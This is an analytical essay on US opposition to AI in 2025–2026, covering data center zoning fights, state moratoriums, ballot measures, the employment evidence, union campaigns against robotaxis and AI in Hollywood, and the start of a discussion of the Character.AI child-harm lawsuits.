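The Howell project would have covered about a twentieth of the township. Whether that would have been harmful depends on what people want the land for. Some residents wanted it to stay agricultural, while the landowners would have gained from the change in use.

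Officials estimated that the data center would bring the township $20 million to $30 million a year, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Livingston County planning commission rejects farmland rezoning for AI data center* (2025). Even the low estimate is about 40 times what Howell's road maintenance tax raises, which is about $495,000 a year.

The state pays for part of that gain. Michigan exempts the equipment in large data centers from its 6% sales and use tax until at least 2050, and that tax helps fund schools statewide. A company that bought $1 billion of equipment would save $60 million, and would save again each time it replaced its servers. Local tax breaks can reduce the gain further, but officials can bargain over them. After Saline Township lost its fight, it approved a much smaller tax break than one of the companies had proposed, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves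 smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026).

The complaint about secrecy was the loudest at the September hearing and one of the best founded, and it can be judged without any calculation. Officials had signed nondisclosure agreements, and residents had to argue about a project whose main customer they couldn't identify.

### Are people really objecting to AI?

*Vox* argued in 2026 that opposition to data centers stands in for a broader dread of AI. Masley reached a different conclusion after reading people's own explanations of their opposition in a survey by Heatmap, an energy news and data company. The disagreement matters to pause activists because people who secretly dread AI should be much easier to recruit than people who only want a quiet street.

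Survey answers and hearing testimony can't settle why people oppose a data center. Residents know that a zoning board can act on noise or a master plan but not on a fear of superintelligence, so they would have had reason to raise land use complaints at the Howell hearing whatever they felt. Someone may also dislike AI first and look for a respectable reason afterwards, which might explain why water is such a prominent complaint when the evidence about it is so mixed.

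Boudreau reported that opposition to local data centers jumped over nine months, which supports *Vox*'s argument. Far too few people came to live near a data center in that time for direct experience to explain the rise. But electricity prices and news coverage of other towns' fights could also have caused it, even if people felt no dread of AI.

The lack of opposition to many of the factories that make AI servers is better evidence for Masley. If dread of AI were the main motive, people should be protesting against these factories too. But the factories bring more permanent jobs than data centers do, and few people know what they make, so the comparison isn't perfect.

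Both views could be right about different people. A poll respondent with no data center nearby is mostly expressing an attitude, probably in part about AI. People who sit in a school auditorium until 2:30 in the morning have usually read about the project, so it makes sense to take their complaints at face value. At the November meeting in Howell, for example, people argued about where data centers belong. One trustee said he was not against them in general, another wanted to consider other locations, and a resident wanted none anywhere in the township.

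### Where rejected projects go

Heatmap found at the start of 2026 that developers eventually cancel about 40% of the data center projects that meet sustained local opposition. But some of those projects would have failed anyway, as with the gas terminals that Boudet studied. Developers often explore several sites for one data center, and some never find a customer or enough power.

Developers may also go ahead with a data center after an application is canceled, as the developer's move from Matthews to Stokes County in North Carolina shows. In Tucson, Arizona, the city council voted in August 2025 against annexing the site of a planned data center. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city limits, and went on with the project. It addressed one of the main complaints by switching to a cooling system that uses very little water. The cancellation rate doesn't measure how often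 developers relocate or revise their projects in this way.

A data center that was rejected in Saline Township, Michigan, is going ahead on the same land. The $7 billion project will serve OpenAI and Oracle. Construction began only weeks after the vote against it, according to *A Michigan farm town voted down plans* (Goldman, 2026). The township settled its lawsuit to avoid an expensive court fight, and board members then survived a recall attempt over the settlement, Bridge Michigan reports.

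Other developers have waited. In May 2026 the warehouse company Prologis withdrew a request to rezone 312 acres in Washington Township, north of Detroit, after months of protest. It said it would hold off until the township had adopted rules for data centers, as Lada (2026) reports. Careful rules like the ones Howell's residents have been drafting could protect a town from the worst projects, but a developer could also learn from them exactly what it has to do to get approval. When Planet Detroit (2025) asked whether Stantec would go ahead in Howell once the moratorium ended, a Stantec spokesman declined to comment.

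## From town boards to state moratoriums and the November 2026 ballot

A developer that loses in one township can try another, but that gets harder if enough places refuse. Opponents of toxic waste made landfills scarce this way in the 1980s. During 2026, resistance to data centers spread from township boards to statehouses, a governor's order and dozens of local ballots.

### Counting the opposition

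Much of the news coverage relies on one tracker, Data Center Watch, which the AI security firm 10a Labs compiles mostly from public sources such as local news. Its first report, in 2025, counted 142 groups opposing data centers in 24 states. By March 2026 the count had reached 833 groups in 49 states. More than half of these appeared in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). A group could be anything from a Facebook page to a nonprofit with paid staff, so the counts are better evidence of how widely the opposition has spread than of how many people take part.

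The same report found that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in those three months. Journalists sometimes overstate this. The Week's *The data center backlash* (2026), for example, describes the projects as "blocked or canceled." Of the $64 billion in projects that the tracker's first report covered, opponents had blocked only $18 billion and delayed $46 billion. A delayed data center may open just a few months late, and even a blocked one can come back, as happened in Saline Township. Data Center Watch sells its project-level data, so readers of the free summary can't check how long a project has to stall before it counts as delayed. Selling this data also gives it some reason to make the opposition look formidable.

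In the second quarter, the total fell by nearly half, to $68 billion. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that opposition weakened, because a few enormous projects can dominate a quarter. Some communities had also begun acting before any developer arrived, according to *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026). Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a data center across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. Independence County, Arkansas, had no proposal when it banned data centers through 2031, citing its limited water supply. A moratorium like this may keep developers away without adding to a count of blocked projects.

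By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, according to Aton (2026) in *Coming to a county near you*. Most of these pauses, like the one in Howell, were temporary and meant to give officials time to write standards. Even so, Aton points out that companies find it much harder to lobby hundreds of local governments than a few statehouses.

Up to this point, the pattern resembles the spread of fracking bans between neighboring towns, which can copy each other without coordinating.

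### Maine and New York

According to Data Center Watch, legislators filed more than 300 bills about data centers in the first six weeks of 2026 and proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states. The bill total includes bills on any aspect of data centers, so the number of states with proposed moratoriums is a better measure of how widely legislators considered stopping construction.

Maine came closest to a statewide ban that spring. Governor Janet Mills vetoed an 18-month moratorium on large data centers in April, according to *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (Casper, 2026). Data Center Watch describes the state as one House vote short of the first statewide ban, but the veto was the decisive obstacle.

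New York's legislature then passed a bill on June 4. News From The States reports that Governor Kathy Hochul, who was running for re-election, had wanted to leave the matter to municipalities. But on July 14 she issued a separate order that made New York the first state with a moratorium.

| | Legislature's bill | Governor's order |
|---|---|---|
| Size of data center | 20 megawatts or more | 50 megawatts or more |
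| What it pauses | State environmental approvals | Discretionary state environmental permits |
| When the pause ends | One year after the law takes effect | When the state completes an environmental study, due within 12 months |
| Main exemptions | Projects already under construction, public research facilities | Applications already complete, and facilities mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research |

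The bill, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026), sets out its purposes mostly as a long list of subjects the state would have to study. They include electricity, water, farmland, greenhouse gases, electronic waste, public subsidies and the effects on disadvantaged communities. Officials would also have to measure noise at regular intervals from the property line out to half a mile. The study could take up to 18 months, so permits might resume six months before it was finished.

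The bill defines a data center by its size and by services such as data processing, web hosting and support for streaming, so a center that stores television shows would count the same as one that trains a chatbot. None of its provisions concern AI models. Kristen Gonzalez, who introduced the Senate version, argued in a New York State Senate announcement that the state needed time to plan because AI was driving demand for huge new data centers. Her case for the bill mentioned AI only as the cause of that demand.

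The rest of the bill would help a wide range of people. Builders would have to pay prevailing wages, which construction unions want. Data centers would have to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030 and 90% by 2040, bear the full cost of the power lines that serve them, and pay for things like heat pumps in nearby homes. The bill is an example of frame bridging because it brings together nearly every complaint about data centers except the fear of what AI might do.

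Hochul's order is narrower than the bill, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes, and it doesn't affect local permits. It was prompted by concerns about energy demand, water, air quality and noise, according to ECOS's *New York Governor Issues First Statewide Moratorium on Large Scale Data Centers*. Its exemptions include Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that gives university researchers access to powerful computers, according to MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. Hochul's office has said the pause should last about a year. But another law firm, Anderson Kill, points out that the pause has no fixed end date and ends with the study's findings, so a late study would prolong it.

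The order may also have ended the bill's chances. Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* predicted that Hochul would veto it by the end of the year. *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026) reported that the bill was still awaiting her decision in early September.

The moratorium alone is unlikely to hold back a leading AI company. According to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*, it is much less significant than one would be in a bigger market such as Virginia, where 11,275 megawatts of data centers were already running. New York could have become a big market, though. Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center* (2026) reports that by May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12,000 megawatts of data centers to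 the state's grid. Many such requests never lead to a building.

A long pause in Texas would matter more, because the state has more data centers than any other except Virginia. Data Center Watch reports that Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered a pause on grid connections and an audit there, which suggests that governors of both parties feel the pressure.

### A national coalition

On June 11, a week after New York's legislature acted, more than 520 organizations sent Congress a letter asking for a nationwide moratorium on approving and building new hyperscale data centers, the very large kind that AI companies favor. The environmental group Food & Water Watch organized the letter. Signers included Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, the consumer and labor alliance Americans for Financial Reform, and Good Jobs First, which tracks business subsidies. The same day, Food & Water Watch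 and others launched a coalition to share resources and enlist national groups' members in state and local campaigns. The coalition also supports the federal moratorium bill that Senator Sanders introduced in March.

This fully meets the definition of scale shift, because people who had fought separate local disputes now had national organizations making one demand on their behalf. The organizers act as brokers, much as Lois Gibbs did for opponents of toxic waste. Emily Wurth of Food & Water Watch credits residents in countless communities and says the national groups are following their lead.

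In the letter quoted in Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), the coalition first cites fossil fuel pollution, water and electricity prices. It then adds that these problems compound AI's effects on society, "including lost jobs, social instability and economic concentration." The coalition therefore objects to AI as well as to data centers, and it goes further in criticizing AI than New York's legislators did. The quoted passage doesn't mention losing control of AI or extinction.

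The signers also seem to want different things from a moratorium. Third Act, a group for older activists, wants time "to get it right." MediaJustice wants a halt until communities have protections and some power over the decisions. Wurth leaves open whether the industry can operate responsibly at all. They can all support a pause for now, but a strong federal law on water and electricity might satisfy only some of them. Moving the Army's missile sites in 1969 similarly satisfied only some opponents. The best-known signers are environmental and progressive groups, while conservative opponents were preparing their own protests for July 18.

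### The November ballot

From the start of 2026 through November 4, voters favored tighter control of data centers in 46 of the 47 local measures they decided. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, takes this count from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections, which found at least 50 measures in 13 states over the year. Of these, 41 were on the ballot on November 3, in ten states. Restrictions won everywhere that day except Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*.

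The measures differed widely. Monterey Park, California, voted in June on whether to prohibit data centers in its land use plan. Voters in Boulder City, Nevada, refused to allow them in a particular valley. A measure in Janesville, Wisconsin, requires voter approval before the city can sell, lease or approve development of one former factory site for a project costing more than $450 million. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* has the wording of these and other measures. They concern rezoning, tax districts and construction costs, and don't mention what AI systems do.

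A tracker has to sort the answers into two sides to add such questions together. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) sensibly counts a "no" to allowing data centers as a vote to restrict them. But the combined total gives a permanent ban the same weight as an advisory vote that officials can ignore, and several of the Illinois measures were advisory.

Ohio had 21 of the November measures. Granville, Piqua and three other communities banned data centers outright, while Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. Campaigners had earlier tried to put a statewide ban with the same limit on the ballot, which required about 413,000 signatures by July 1. Voters decided no statewide measure in November, so the movement's gains in Ohio were local. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) reports that a statewide campaign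 called Conserve Ohio worked with local leaders on the wording of many of the measures.

The 25-megawatt limit also came closer than any of the other measures to singling out AI. MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks state and local policy, notes that many developers of AI training or inference sites want more power than that. A town can therefore keep out most large AI data centers while allowing a smaller one that hosts websites. But like any data center moratorium, the limit treats training and inference alike.

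### How much the margins mean

The margins were wide. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters across the November measures took the side against data centers. In Monterey Park, early returns showed more than 86% in favor of the ban, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The margin was narrower in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where voters decided in April, 66% to 34%, to require their approval for large tax-funded development districts.

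These places are not a fair sample of the country. More than half of the November measures began as citizens' initiatives, which usually means that opponents had already organized. The totals also leave out campaigns that failed to reach the ballot. In Missouri, opponents in Joplin collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed, and a judge in Independence ruled that residents couldn't force a vote on tax breaks for a data center. By September, Data Center Watch knew of 17 measures that had advanced and ten that had not.

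Selection probably explains only a small part of the margin, though. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University that Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centers, and most of them did not live in a town with a measure on the ballot. In November, opponents also had to persuade general election voters, most of whom had come to vote for other reasons. The result is therefore good evidence of broad agreement but weaker evidence of commitment, because voting on one more measure takes much less effort than sitting through a hearing that lasts until 2:30 in the morning.

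Some of the victories also did little to hinder the industry. The Port Washington measure came too late to affect the $15 billion data center that OpenAI and Oracle were building there, according to Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026). A ban in a town where no developer wanted to build has no immediate effect, although each one leaves rejected developers with fewer places to go.

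### The candidates and AI itself

Candidates in both parties ran against data centers. Chuck Gray won the Republican primary for Wyoming's House seat after promising to "stop data centers" and calling for a federal ban (Axios, *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*, 2026). In Utah, the president of the state senate lost his Republican primary after helping approve a 62-square-mile facility. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, called his opponent in Ohio "the face of data centers" and won a seat in the US Senate.

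The longest list of winners is in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot — and They Lost Everywhere* (Ruddock, 2026), which an advocacy group published. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine both want to pause data center construction in their states, so Maine may get the moratorium that Mills vetoed. Gina Hinojosa, who won in Texas, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could meet. The state's new senator, James Talarico, wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centers that could cost Texas $3.3 billion. Democrats also took control of Georgia's Public Service Commission for the first time since 1996.

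These results do not establish that data centers decided the elections. Ruddock concedes that one issue rarely decides a statewide race, and many of the candidates presented data centers as part of a larger complaint about the cost of living. Data Center Watch, which has a commercial interest in stressing the political danger, wrote in September that there was "limited evidence" that a candidate's position on data centers consistently decides elections.

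Pause activists care more about whether these winners would also restrict AI models, and the winners' best-known promises give little sign that they would. Those promises concern construction, taxes and electricity bills, and a governor could keep all of them without limiting what any company trains. Michigan's new senator, Abdul El-Sayed, comes closer than most because he supports federal regulation as well as moratoriums, but the regulation he described to local reporters was of the data center industry. Some of the winners may well favor rules on AI models too, but their campaigns didn't depend on it, so voters who elected them over power bills would have little reason to press them for such rules.

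New York shows that a state can restrict data center construction and regulate AI developers through separate laws. In September, Hochul announced new safety and incident reporting requirements, apparently under the RAISE Act, the state's law on developers of the most capable AI models. *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* (Hallum, 2026) presented them as rules for data center developers and operators. If people in the property business can confuse the two kinds of rule, voters probably can too. The confusion might help a politician who wants credit for both, but it could also lead people to think a construction pause has dealt with the dangers of AI.

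### What cities and the industry did next

Boise, Idaho, acted fastest after the election. Its mayor proposed a moratorium on "mega data centers" on November 6, and the city council approved it four days later, even though nobody had applied to build one. On November 9, the council in Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its existing moratorium until the end of June 2027.

Greenwood's other examples show less momentum. Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted a four-month pause in August. On November 9, its council spent more than three hours on proposed zoning rules before sending part of them back to a commission. In Memphis, where xAI already has its data centers, the council split 6–6 in October over an 18-month moratorium, then passed a 135-day one by 7 votes to 5. It met again after the election but decided nothing.

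The industry was slow to respond before the vote. Axios reported that Republican operatives were arguing in August over who had failed to foresee the backlash and who should pay to contain it. One complained that party groups had raised money from technology companies but withheld it from candidates who needed help. President Trump called the opposition a "China PR thing," a claim that experts told PolitiFact was exaggerated.

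Construction unions may be companies' most useful allies in local fights. Their members often come to packed council meetings and answer complaints in a way that executives rarely do, according to Levy's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*. Union leaders say their ranks are growing faster than they have ever seen, and technology companies are spending millions on training programs. A campaign to unite people worried about jobs with people worried about data centers will have to deal with workers whose jobs depend on data center construction.

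Developers could also ask state legislatures to override the local bans. Texas overrode Denton's fracking ban six months after the city's voters passed it, and a single similar law in Ohio could undo most of what opponents won there in November. But 71% of Ohioans favor a temporary ban, so legislators would be taking a considerable risk.

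## Job losses: strikes, contracts and driverless vehicles

About seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but towns don't vote on whether an insurance company may replace its claims staff with AI. The company decides in private, often cutting a few positions at a time across several cities. Residents of Howell knew which fields the data center would cover and which evening to turn up. A worker who loses a job usually has no such place or date, and may not know whether AI was the reason, because some employers blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway and others prefer not to mention it.

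This largely explains why the most common fear about AI has produced less street protest than data centers have. But workers can also protest by striking. In 2023, Hollywood writers and actors went on strike for months, partly over AI, in far larger numbers than have attended any data center hearing.

### What payroll records show

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. They followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and compared employment across the groups since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

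There was no sign of widespread job losses in the sample. Employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% from its 2022 level in the two most exposed groups, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. There was no comparable shortfall among more experienced workers.

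The 19% is a relative gap between groups of occupations, not the share of these young people who are out of work. If two groups of occupations each employ 100 young workers and ten people move from the first to the second, the first then employs 90 and the second 110. That is an 18% shortfall by the same measure, although everybody still has a job. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, while it grew in every older age group. Young workers do seem to have lost ground, but by less than a reader might infer from the 19%.

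By the simpler measure the researchers now prefer, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later, an increase of four percentage points. Comparing the 19% with the 13% decline reported in the first version of the study, in August 2025, would exaggerate the increase to six points, because the 13% came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm.

Whether AI caused the gap is still in dispute, and the researchers don't claim to know. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the new results, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that the gap persists when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and that it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. It is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves.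 On the other side, the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records and found that AI had essentially no effect on their earnings or hours. But their data ended in 2024, and Danish employers may behave differently from American ones. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared American firms that had adopted AI with firms that hadn't. Junior employment fell at the adopters, mostly because they hired fewer people. That supports the Stanford results, but firms that adopt AI may differ from other firms in ways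 that also affect hiring.

AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, though nobody has established by how much, and it had not caused mass unemployment by mid-2026. The Stanford gap comes mainly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals, which makes the people affected harder to organize. A graduate who never gets hired has no union or coworkers to organize with, and she can't be sure that a job for her would have existed without AI.

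### Why the unemployed rarely march

Older research on unemployment gives little reason to expect a mass movement of people who have lost work to AI. The classic study is of Marienthal, an Austrian village where almost everyone depended on a textile mill that closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that the villagers became resigned instead of rebellious. They had more free time but borrowed fewer library books and took less part in politics. In the United States, Kay Schlozman and Sidney Verba found in *Injury to Insult* (1979) that unemployment caused hardship, but the unemployed seldom acted together politically.

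Most job losses lack a local target for protest, but there are exceptions. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward describe in *Poor People's Movements* (1977) how jobless Americans in the early 1930s formed councils that blocked evictions and crowded into relief offices until officials paid out. These campaigns had local targets because protesters could gather at the address of an eviction or press a relief official who had the power to approve aid.

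Workers who fear losing their jobs are in a much stronger position than people who have already lost them, especially if they have a union. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers from Maine to Texas struck for three days over pay and automation. They later accepted a contract that allowed new technology but guaranteed jobs alongside it. Most workers exposed to AI could not do this, because only about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union.

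### What writers and actors won

About 11,500 film and television writers went on strike in May 2023, and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, which has around 160,000 members, followed in July. The writers stayed out for 148 days and the actors for 118. Both unions also wanted higher pay and a bigger share of streaming income, so not every picket was a protest against AI.

The writers wanted to stop studios from using AI to pay them less, but did not ask for a total ban. Rewriting someone else's script pays less than writing an original one, so a studio could have used a chatbot to produce a poor first draft and then hired a writer to fix it at the lower rate. The 2023 contract closed this loophole by establishing that AI output does not count as a writer's work. Studios must also tell writers when they give them AI-generated material, and can't force them to use AI. Writers may use it if the company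 agrees, as Understanding AI notes.

Actors won control over digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of their voice or appearance. Studios must get an actor's consent to make one and must pay for it. Actors have less protection against wholly synthetic performers that don't resemble anyone in particular. A studio that wants to use one in place of a human actor has to notify the union and bargain over it, but the union can't simply refuse.

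Neither contract kept AI companies from training on existing films and scripts, although this was the part of the dispute closest to AI development. The writers' union left the issue unresolved, reserving only the right to argue that such training was illegal.

Video game performers in SAG-AFTRA struck for almost 11 months from July 2024, mainly over AI. They won rules on consent and disclosure, and the right to suspend their consent during a strike. Without that right, a company could keep producing new dialogue from a performer's replica while the performer was on strike. AI can therefore weaken strikes, which gives unions a reason to bargain over it early.

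The contracts could not protect writers from other causes of job loss. Television writing jobs fell by about 42% in the 2023–24 season, according to Writers Guild figures, largely because studios ordered fewer shows and the strike had stopped work.

### Drivers against Waymo in Massachusetts

Driverless taxis are the form of automation most like data centers as a target for local opposition. People can see the cars, Alphabet's Waymo owns most of them, and in many places officials must approve them before they can carry passengers. Drivers also know each other. Jean Fredo, an Uber driver in the Boston area, helped sign up hundreds of others at airports and other gathering spots, according to *Uber drivers in Massachusetts just pulled off the biggest labor win* (Willingham, 2026).

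Massachusetts lets companies test autonomous vehicles but requires a licensed human in the car. In June 2025, unions went to the State House to support a bill that would keep a human operator in every autonomous vehicle. They also opposed a bill that Waymo had sponsored, according to the Teamsters (2025), who represent many truck and delivery drivers. The Boston Globe's *Driverless car policy facing union, industry traffic jam* (2025) reports that the head of the Greater Boston Labor Council said driverless vehicles would displace about 70,000 app-based drivers and tens of thousands of Teamsters. These figures assume that every one of those workers would lose the work, so they are better understood as the number at risk.

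A month later, the Boston City Council held a four-hour hearing. Only several dozen opponents came to the rally beforehand, according to GBH's *Driverless cars run into resistance at Boston City Council* (2025). Supporters of the cars also spoke, including Carl Richardson, who coordinates disability access at the State House. He answered the argument about jobs by asking how many he had turned down "because I can't get there." Waymo's representatives said its cars had driven 71 million miles on public roads, but conceded that the company was still testing them in snow.

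City councilors then proposed an ordinance that would commission a study, create an advisory board and guide future rules, according to a Teamsters press release (2025). The proposal would also have kept self-driving cars off Boston's streets until the study was finished and required a human safety operator in each one after that, according to Bloomberg Government's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025). Having to pay an operator in each car would remove most of a robotaxi's commercial advantage.

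The drivers' biggest success was in Massachusetts, where Governor Maura Healey's administration had planned to legalize driverless ride services as part of an economic development bill. The administration dropped the plan in the spring of 2026 after labor leaders met the state's economic development secretary, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*. The drivers' influence came from their numbers as voters and union members, not from a crowd of thousands, as the headline might suggest. In May 2026, the App Drivers Union became the first certified union of ride-hailing drivers in the country, and it could eventually represent nearly 70,000 people.

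The unions could not get their own bill passed, however. In July 2026 the state senate put it into a study order (FastDemocracy, *An Act relative to the safety of autonomous vehicles*, 2025), which usually ends a bill's chances for the session. This suits the drivers for now, because the existing rules already require a human in the car. The unions were still campaigning in October 2026, when *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026) reported another rally and more testimony, 16 months after the State House hearing. Unlike a residents' group such as Howell's, an established union has staff and dues to keep a campaign going.

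### Where drivers have less leverage

By May 2026, labor groups had blocked bills favorable to autonomous vehicle companies in at least eight states that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026). Some of those bills might have failed anyway, since most bills do. In February, New York Governor Hochul withdrew a proposal for robotaxis upstate. The Star's *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal* (2026) reports that a group representing 28,000 professional drivers praised her decision. New York City's test of eight Waymo cars expired on March 31, according to Zipper's *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (2026).

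The Minneapolis city council passed rules that would have put a human safety monitor in every robotaxi, to protect thousands of rideshare jobs. *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the monitors would have earned at least the minimum wage. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the rules, calling them a back-door ban, and on October 15 the council fell two votes short of the nine it needed to override him. Supporters plan to try again, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). Frey's description seems fair, because the rules would have removed the main reason to run a driverless taxi.

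Blocking a bill helps drivers only where the law forbids driverless taxis by default. Georgia law broadly permits them, and Waymo's cars had driven more than 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a human driver by the end of March 2026. Drivers there say their income has fallen, but their union's only evidence is anecdotes and screenshots from a WhatsApp group. The union also concedes that gas and insurance costs may have contributed, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). In Philadelphia, about 100 people rallied before a council hearing in May, but WHYY's *Philadelphia officials question city’s lack of power over driverless cars* (2026) explains that the city has little power over the cars. The crowd in Boston was about the same size, but driverless taxis needed permission to operate there and did not in Philadelphia.

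In San Francisco, where Waymo already operates commercially, drivers, firefighters and city workers rallied in March 2026 to demand that officials remove the company's cars until it could guarantee safety and protect jobs, according to SEIU 1021's *Uber and Lyft drivers join freight, delivery, and San Francisco city*. It is much harder for unions to win the removal of a service that passengers are used to than a delay before it arrives, so drivers have a better chance if they campaign early.

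### Control over AI, or a halt to it

These campaigns made different demands, but nearly all concern how employers and companies use AI. A studio can comply with its contracts while AI companies build more capable video models. Waymo can keep improving its software in Massachusetts as long as somebody sits in the car. Even the human-operator rules, the strictest of the demands, would restrict a finished product but not research.

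Restrictions on the use of AI could indirectly slow frontier development. Investors fund expensive training runs partly because they expect AI to replace a great deal of paid work, and they would have less reason to invest if unions made that difficult across much of the economy. But the restrictions would have to extend far beyond taxis and film studios, to offices where hardly anyone belongs to a union. Companies could also still sell their models in other countries.

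Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter about technology and labor, told Understanding AI that many people in the labor movement see AI as the latest form of automation or surveillance. On that view, the natural response is to bargain over it, as unions have done with earlier machines. Merchant also doubted that the head of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, could say clearly what they wanted from AI policy.

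Some unions have taken positions on AI issues beyond the workplace. SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Earlier that month, he had signed two other bills the union supported, which protected performers against unauthorized digital replicas. SAG-AFTRA therefore backed AI safety legislation while also pursuing its members' more immediate interests. Unions have also joined a wide range of other groups in signing the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

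But Merchant said that Senator Sanders's talk of existential risk is "alienating among certain people on the labor left." Some of them think that technology companies exaggerate how fast AI is improving. To them, a warning that AI could soon take over the world sounds like more exaggeration, even when it comes from the industry's opponents. This is a real obstacle, since safety advocates worry about AI precisely because they think it is advancing quickly.

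The size of the obstacle is unclear, because Merchant was describing certain people he knows of, and nobody has counted them. SAG-AFTRA's endorsement of SB 1047 is firmer evidence that a union can work with safety advocates, but endorsing a bill takes very little effort and does not show that actors would strike over extinction risk. The bill was also much easier for a union to support than a frontier pause, because it would have let companies keep training new models.

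The two groups could still find some common ground in the timing of job losses. A pause would not help workers whose employers are already replacing staff with existing models, but it could protect workers whose jobs only a future model could do. Safety advocates who want union support would probably do better with that argument than with a general warning about extinction, but they would have to convince skeptical workers that much more capable models are coming.

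### The bans voters would accept

Most voters are less willing to restrict automation than the drivers' unions are. The poll by The Argument found general opposition to bans, except in software engineering and manufacturing. The magazine attributes these exceptions to the two fields' exposure to AI.

That explanation fits software engineering better than manufacturing. Language models can do a good deal of a programmer's job but much less of a factory worker's, and the automation that people associate with factories is mostly robots and other machinery introduced over decades. Voters may also think factory jobs are especially worth saving, for reasons unrelated to AI. Still, if support for bans does follow visible job losses, it could grow in other industries as AI spreads.

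Voters also said they would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, if AI caused some of the widespread problems they fear. The Argument's editor, Jerusalem Demsas, cautioned that people haven't thought through what such policies would involve, and that $15,000 a year is a very different proposal from $50,000. The popularity of these ideas complicates matters for pause activists, because money can settle a complaint about lost income without slowing AI. Uber already supports a transition plan for drivers who lose their work to autonomous cars.

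## Harm to children and the defense of state AI laws

A small number of families have had so much influence on lawmakers probably in part because they have evidence of what happened. Parents who sue a chatbot company often have a record of the conversations on their child's phone, whereas a worker who loses a job can rarely show that AI was the reason. Concern about children also helped stop Congress in 2025 from blocking nearly every kind of state AI law, including laws on catastrophic risk unrelated to children.

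### The Garcia and Raine lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where people talk to AI characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she argued that the app was a defective product. She alleged that the company had designed the app to make children emotionally dependent on it, that a chatbot had drawn her son into sexual conversations, and that nobody had warned parents.

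Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech, and Google said it had not built or run the app. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead against both companies. She wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. No appeals court reviewed that ruling and no jury heard the case, because Character.AI settled with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026).

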